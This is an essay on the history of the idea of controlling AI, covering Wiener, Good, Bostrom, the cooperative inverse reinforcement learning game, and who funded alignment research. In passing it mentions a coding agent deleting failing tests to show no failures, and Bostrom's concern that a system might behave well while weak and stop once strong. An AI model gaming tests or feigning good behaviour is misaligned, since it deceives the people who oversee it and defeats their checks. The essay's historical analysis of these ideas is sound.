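Civilian researchers working on industrial plants and cockpits mostly did not assume an adversary. They studied dangers such as a stuck valve, a misleading light, a skipped checklist or a tired pilot. Billings even listed an airliner that a Soviet fighter shot down in 1983, after it had strayed into Soviet airspace, as a case of wrong coordinates in the navigation system. A later inquiry blamed the crew for not noticing that the autopilot had failed to follow the planned route. In both accounts, the shootdown was the last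 step in an accident that began with an unnoticed error in the cockpit.

Airlines and nuclear plants face hijackers and saboteurs, but mostly leave them to security staff. Banks, by contrast, worried about dishonest clerks without any prompting from the military. Civilian researchers therefore seem to have considered an adversary when their problem involved one.

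## Where the AI alignment field got its idea of control

Researchers who studied power plants and cockpits mostly worried that a machine would break or that its operator would misread it. AI alignment began with the worry that a machine might work perfectly but pursue the wrong goal, and that people would be unable to stop it. Norbert Wiener, one of the first people to explain this danger, had spent part of the Second World War trying to improve anti-aircraft guns, so the idea could have a military origin that wouldn't appear in any research budget.

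### Too fast to correct

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, gave cybernetics its name. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued against the belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. One of his examples was checkers programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training and play. The article began as a lecture to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a civilian body.

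Wiener thought people could lose control of machines simply because the machines were fast. A person might not understand what a machine had done until long after it had finished, when criticism was useless. He compared this to a driver who sees a wall too late to stop.

An off-switch would not solve the problem, because people might not know when to use it. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a disorder in which a patient's muscles work but the patient cannot sense their position, and so cannot stand. The operators at Three Mile Island later had all the controls they needed but similarly lacked the information to know when to use them.

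Wiener also worried that a machine might be given the wrong goal. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner by making bottles nobody would buy. A coding agent makes a similar mistake when it deletes failing tests because its user asked for a program with no failures. Wiener's military example was a machine that learned to fight a push-button war. It would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points while destroying the country.

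Wiener joined the worries about speed and purpose in one sentence. He wrote that if a machine acts too fast for people to step in, they need to know beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and two other computer scientists at Berkeley, opens with that sentence but has an ellipsis where Wiener explained that the machine is too fast. They may only have wanted a shorter quotation, but the cut matches what happened to the two worries later, with Air Force planners writing about speed and alignment researchers mostly about purpose.

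Wiener also saw a moral problem in control. He compared it to slavery, in which the owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but a slave cannot be completely both. The comparison survives in a 2022 argument by the philosopher Sven Nyholm, cited by Chin and colleagues, that self-control is usually good but control over others may not be. His argument could apply to some kinds of control over AI.

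### Modeling the enemy pilot

Peter Galison, a historian of science at Harvard, argues that cybernetics grew out of a particular picture of the enemy, an argument he summarized in the interview *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003). In September 1940 Wiener offered his services to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research. He began designing a device to predict where a German aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The shell could take up to 20 seconds to arrive, and an aircraft flying at 360 kilometers an hour covers two kilometers in that time.

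The device described an aircraft's recent movements statistically and used them to predict the next ones. Wiener could not question the pilot, and he didn't need to know whether a swerve came from the pilot, the aircraft's design or the wind. He treated pilot and aircraft as a single machine that corrected itself. The device needed new data for each pilot, because data from one was little use for predicting another. Its predictions never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead, which was too short to help a gunner, but the officials who saw it found even those predictions uncanny.

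Wiener then analyzed the Allied gunner in the same way, since the gunner's reaction time also affected where the shell went. By the end of the war, according to Galison, Wiener had extended this analysis from the enemy to people in general, treating all human purpose as a kind of feedback.

The gunner's delay may be the most direct link between the war and the 1960 article. In both, a person is part of a system with something much faster, and the designer has to allow for the person's slowness. Wiener had spent years calculating the effects of this delay, though his example of the driver shows that he could have noticed it without the war.

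### Feedback without an enemy

Galison does not claim that cybernetics required a war, because as a historian, he told Najafi, he would never say something could not have happened otherwise. He also rejected the view that an idea has "infinite inertia" and always carries its original setting. But he thought it equally wrong to suppose that people can borrow cybernetics without any of its military associations.

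Engineers had already used feedback in the governors of nineteenth-century steam engines. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, agrees that the field's founding paper of 1943 came out of the anti-aircraft work, but he attributes the paper's merging of machines, animals and people partly to Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist and friend of Wiener's.

The media historian Geoghegan gives much of the credit to anthropologists, particularly Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson, and to officers of the Macy and Rockefeller foundations, who wanted to apply science to social problems. He thinks there would have been no "cybernetics moment" without them. In a discussion of his book with Babintseva and others, the sociologist Martha Lampland objected that he had left out another interwar civilian source, the scientific management of work.

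Geoghegan and Galison partly explain different things. The role of foundations can explain how cybernetics spread through the social sciences, even if work on the anti-aircraft predictor explains what Wiener brought to it. Wiener's contribution matters more to the history of AI control than that spread does.

The best objection to a wartime origin comes from the 1960 article, because the dangerous machine it describes is not an enemy. Wiener distinguished between an opponent who bluffs and changes strategy, as a pilot might, and one like nature, which is hard to understand but doesn't try to deceive anyone. His bottle factory is much closer to nature, since it does exactly what its owner asked and the fault is in the request.

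Wiener took the idea of this kind of danger largely from stories. In "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener also cited the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom will not stop fetching water. The Victorian writer Samuel Butler, whom he cited too, predicted that machines might come to rule people, so the fear of losing control of a machine was decades older than the anti-aircraft work.

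### A refusal about missiles

After the war, Wiener turned against military research. A scientist working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a paper he had written for the government during the war. Wiener refused and published his reply in the Atlantic Monthly as *A Scientist Rebels* (1947). He wrote that the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that providing scientific information was "not a necessarily innocent act". He did not expect to publish anything more that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

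Wiener knew that the company could probably get the paper from the government, so his refusal was mostly a protest. He also acknowledged some responsibility of his own. In a passage from his 1948 book, reprinted in Radical Notes' *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, he wrote that the founders of cybernetics were in a moral position that was "not very comfortable".

Wiener's case is hard to classify because military patronage gave him much of the experience he used to warn people about machines the military might want. A sponsor's needs did not dictate the warning, but without the war he might have had less reason to think about slow gunners or to distrust the people who would own the machines. The military may have influenced his ideas about control by giving him something to object to, as with the computer scientists who opposed Strategic Computing in the 1980s.

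### A machine docile enough to explain itself

The statistician I. J. Good had even closer ties to the wartime state. He worked on codebreaking during the war, according to organism.earth's *Irving John Good*, and later spent about a decade at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

Good first described his best-known idea in a lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He predicted an "explosion" once a machine could design a better machine. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of humanity, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

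In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good made the reasoning explicit. An ultraintelligent machine would surpass people at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines, so it could design better machines, which could design better ones in turn. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

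Under that condition, people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, and they could hardly trust its advice unless it were already docile. Good was recommending the project as well as warning about it, but Gizmodo points out that writers who quote him often leave out both the condition and his opening claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

Good's codebreaking does not explain much of this. It probably helped convince him that machines could outdo people at difficult mental work, but his argument doesn't depend on having an enemy or keeping secrets. By 1965 he held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. The evidence for a military influence is therefore mostly biographical.

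### The control problem as a problem of employment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the term "control problem" in *Superintelligence* (2014). He treated it as a version of what economists call the principal–agent problem, which arises when one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who knows more about the job and may want something different. For example, a shop owner who cannot watch every sale might pay an assistant on commission, then find that the assistant talks customers into buying things they later return.

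Bostrom thought a project to build superintelligence would face two problems. The sponsor has to get the developers to act in its interest, which people already know something about from running companies and governments. The developers then have to get the system to act in theirs. Testing helps less with the system than with an employee on probation, because a clever system might behave well while it was weak and stop once it was strong. Bostrom considered both limiting what the system can do, for instance by keeping it on an isolated computer, and shaping its goals.

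The alignment field took this way of thinking from the study of business. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite a 1976 paper on managers and owners, and a 1975 paper on employers who reward one thing while hoping for another. Bostrom did not need a military source for the idea, although one could have suggested it, since officers have the same difficulty with subordinates.

### A robot that does not know what people want

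Stuart Russell, one of the four Berkeley researchers, proposed that designers stop giving machines fixed goals. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argued that a machine should try to satisfy people's preferences while remaining uncertain about what they are, and learn about them from people's behavior.

Uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let people stop it. Let *U* be the value to a person of some action, with doing nothing worth 0. A machine that simply acts achieves E[*U*] on average. If it asks first, and the person always judges correctly, it achieves E[max(*U*, 0)], and

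E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

Asking is therefore never worse than acting or doing nothing, as long as asking has no downside of its own. Suppose a digital assistant estimates a 60% chance that booking a flight would be worth 10 to its user and a 40% chance that it would be worth −10. Booking without asking is worth 2 on average, and asking is worth 6, because the user would turn down a bad booking.

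The advantage of asking depends heavily on the user. If the user approved every good booking but refused only 13.6% of the bad ones, asking would be worth about 2.5, and a short delay could cancel the remaining advantage. The 13.6% figure is the refusal rate in Anthropic's test of permission prompts. The advantage would also disappear if the machine became certain, rightly or wrongly, about what the user wanted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) adds that there may be no time to ask in an emergency, which was Wiener's point about speed.

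Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned the general idea into a game played by a human and a robot. Both receive the same score, which depends on what the human wants, but only the human knows what that is. In their example, the players make office supplies. The human values each paperclip at *θ* and each staple at 1 − *θ*, where *θ* is a number between 0 and 1. The human makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

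Suppose *θ* is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each item, worth 1. But the robot would take two staples as a sign of a stronger preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. The human therefore has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, although nobody programmed either behavior.

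They also ran simulations in which a robot learned to move around a grid from a demonstration. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, demonstrations designed to teach worked better than ones that went straight for the highest reward.

The game leaves out some of what Wiener and Bostrom feared. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a robot is misaligned only because it lacks information, since designers who knew the right goal could program it in. That is doubtful for a large AI model, which may pick up behaviors in training that its developers did not choose. The game also assumes that the human knows exactly what they want. Its best solution requires both players to follow a coordinated plan, which the researchers call "clearly infeasible in reality".

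### DARPA in the acknowledgements

DARPA helped pay for this research. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues credit its SIMPLEX program and a contract with its Defense Sciences Office, so the two credits may refer to the same money. They also thank the Future of Life Institute (a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology) and two Berkeley centers, the Center for Human Compatible AI and Deep Drive. Hadfield-Menell had a National Science Foundation fellowship.

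DARPA's *SIMPLEX* describes the program's aim as developing mathematical frameworks and tools for analyzing scientific data. The program was not about controlling robots. But according to ExecutiveGov, the agency's call for proposals listed "autonomous platforms" along with neuroscience, materials, climate science and diseases. A robot that infers what someone wants from a few actions could fit under that heading, or under the program's general search for ways to draw conclusions from data.

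This defense-funded paper has one of the least military ideas of control in AI. The human and robot are partners with a shared score, and the human teaches by example instead of giving orders. Any effect of DARPA's needs on this idea is hard to see.

The acknowledgement doesn't say how much each funder contributed or what the researchers promised in return. They may also have described the project differently to DARPA, as the Air Force did with Simon McCandlish's experiment at MIT. The paper also draws on older military-funded work. The mathematics of making decisions one step at a time owes much to Richard Bellman, who worked on it at RAND in the 1950s. But a warehouse manager can use the same mathematics to decide when to reorder stock, so it is not obvious what military assumption it would carry.

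*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, from the same month, credits no defense sponsor. Paul Christiano, one of its authors, had a grant from the Future of Life Institute and did less than half of his work as a contractor for Theiss Research and at OpenAI. The authors also thank Google Brain, an AI laboratory inside Google, for its support.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behavior that can result from poor design. It lists attacks on AI systems and the misuse of AI as separate, related subjects. Its examples of where accidents might matter include industrial processes and health care, which makes the paper closer to the research on chemical plants than to the military's work on malicious users.

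Neither paper starts by assuming an adversary, although only one had military funding. Two papers are too few to show that the source of funding made no difference, but they show that an acknowledgment of DARPA funding is a poor guide to how researchers think about control. AI safety researchers who later treated models as possible adversaries could not have got that approach from either paper.

### Donors, then companies and governments

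Individual donors and foundations paid for much of the early work on alignment. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studied the risks of very advanced AI. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, and that year it awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.5 million to start the Berkeley center that Russell led. Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

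These sponsors could also shape research. Many were worried about human extinction, so researchers who applied to them for funding had a reason to present a robot's misunderstanding as an early form of a much larger disaster. Those researchers may have been sincere, as may those who mentioned command and control in their proposals in the 1960s.

Companies became more important as they hired alignment researchers and gave them access to large models. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new alignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, but it disbanded the team in May 2024. AI companies rarely publish what they spend on alignment, so outsiders can't reliably calculate the field's total spending. Their safety policies now cover both loss of control and malicious use. The AI company xAI, for example, divides the main risks into these two categories, according to Chin and colleagues.

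Governments were the last to get involved. Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute to emphasize threats such as cyberattacks and the use of AI to develop weapons. The institute is part of a civilian science department but works with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory.

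The institute still supported alignment research after changing its name, although the new name might suggest a shift in focus from accidents to adversaries. Five months after the change, it launched the Alignment Project, a research fund with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. Amazon's cloud computing business and Anthropic were among the backers. A grant from such a fund may combine money from a security institute, an AI company and a charity.
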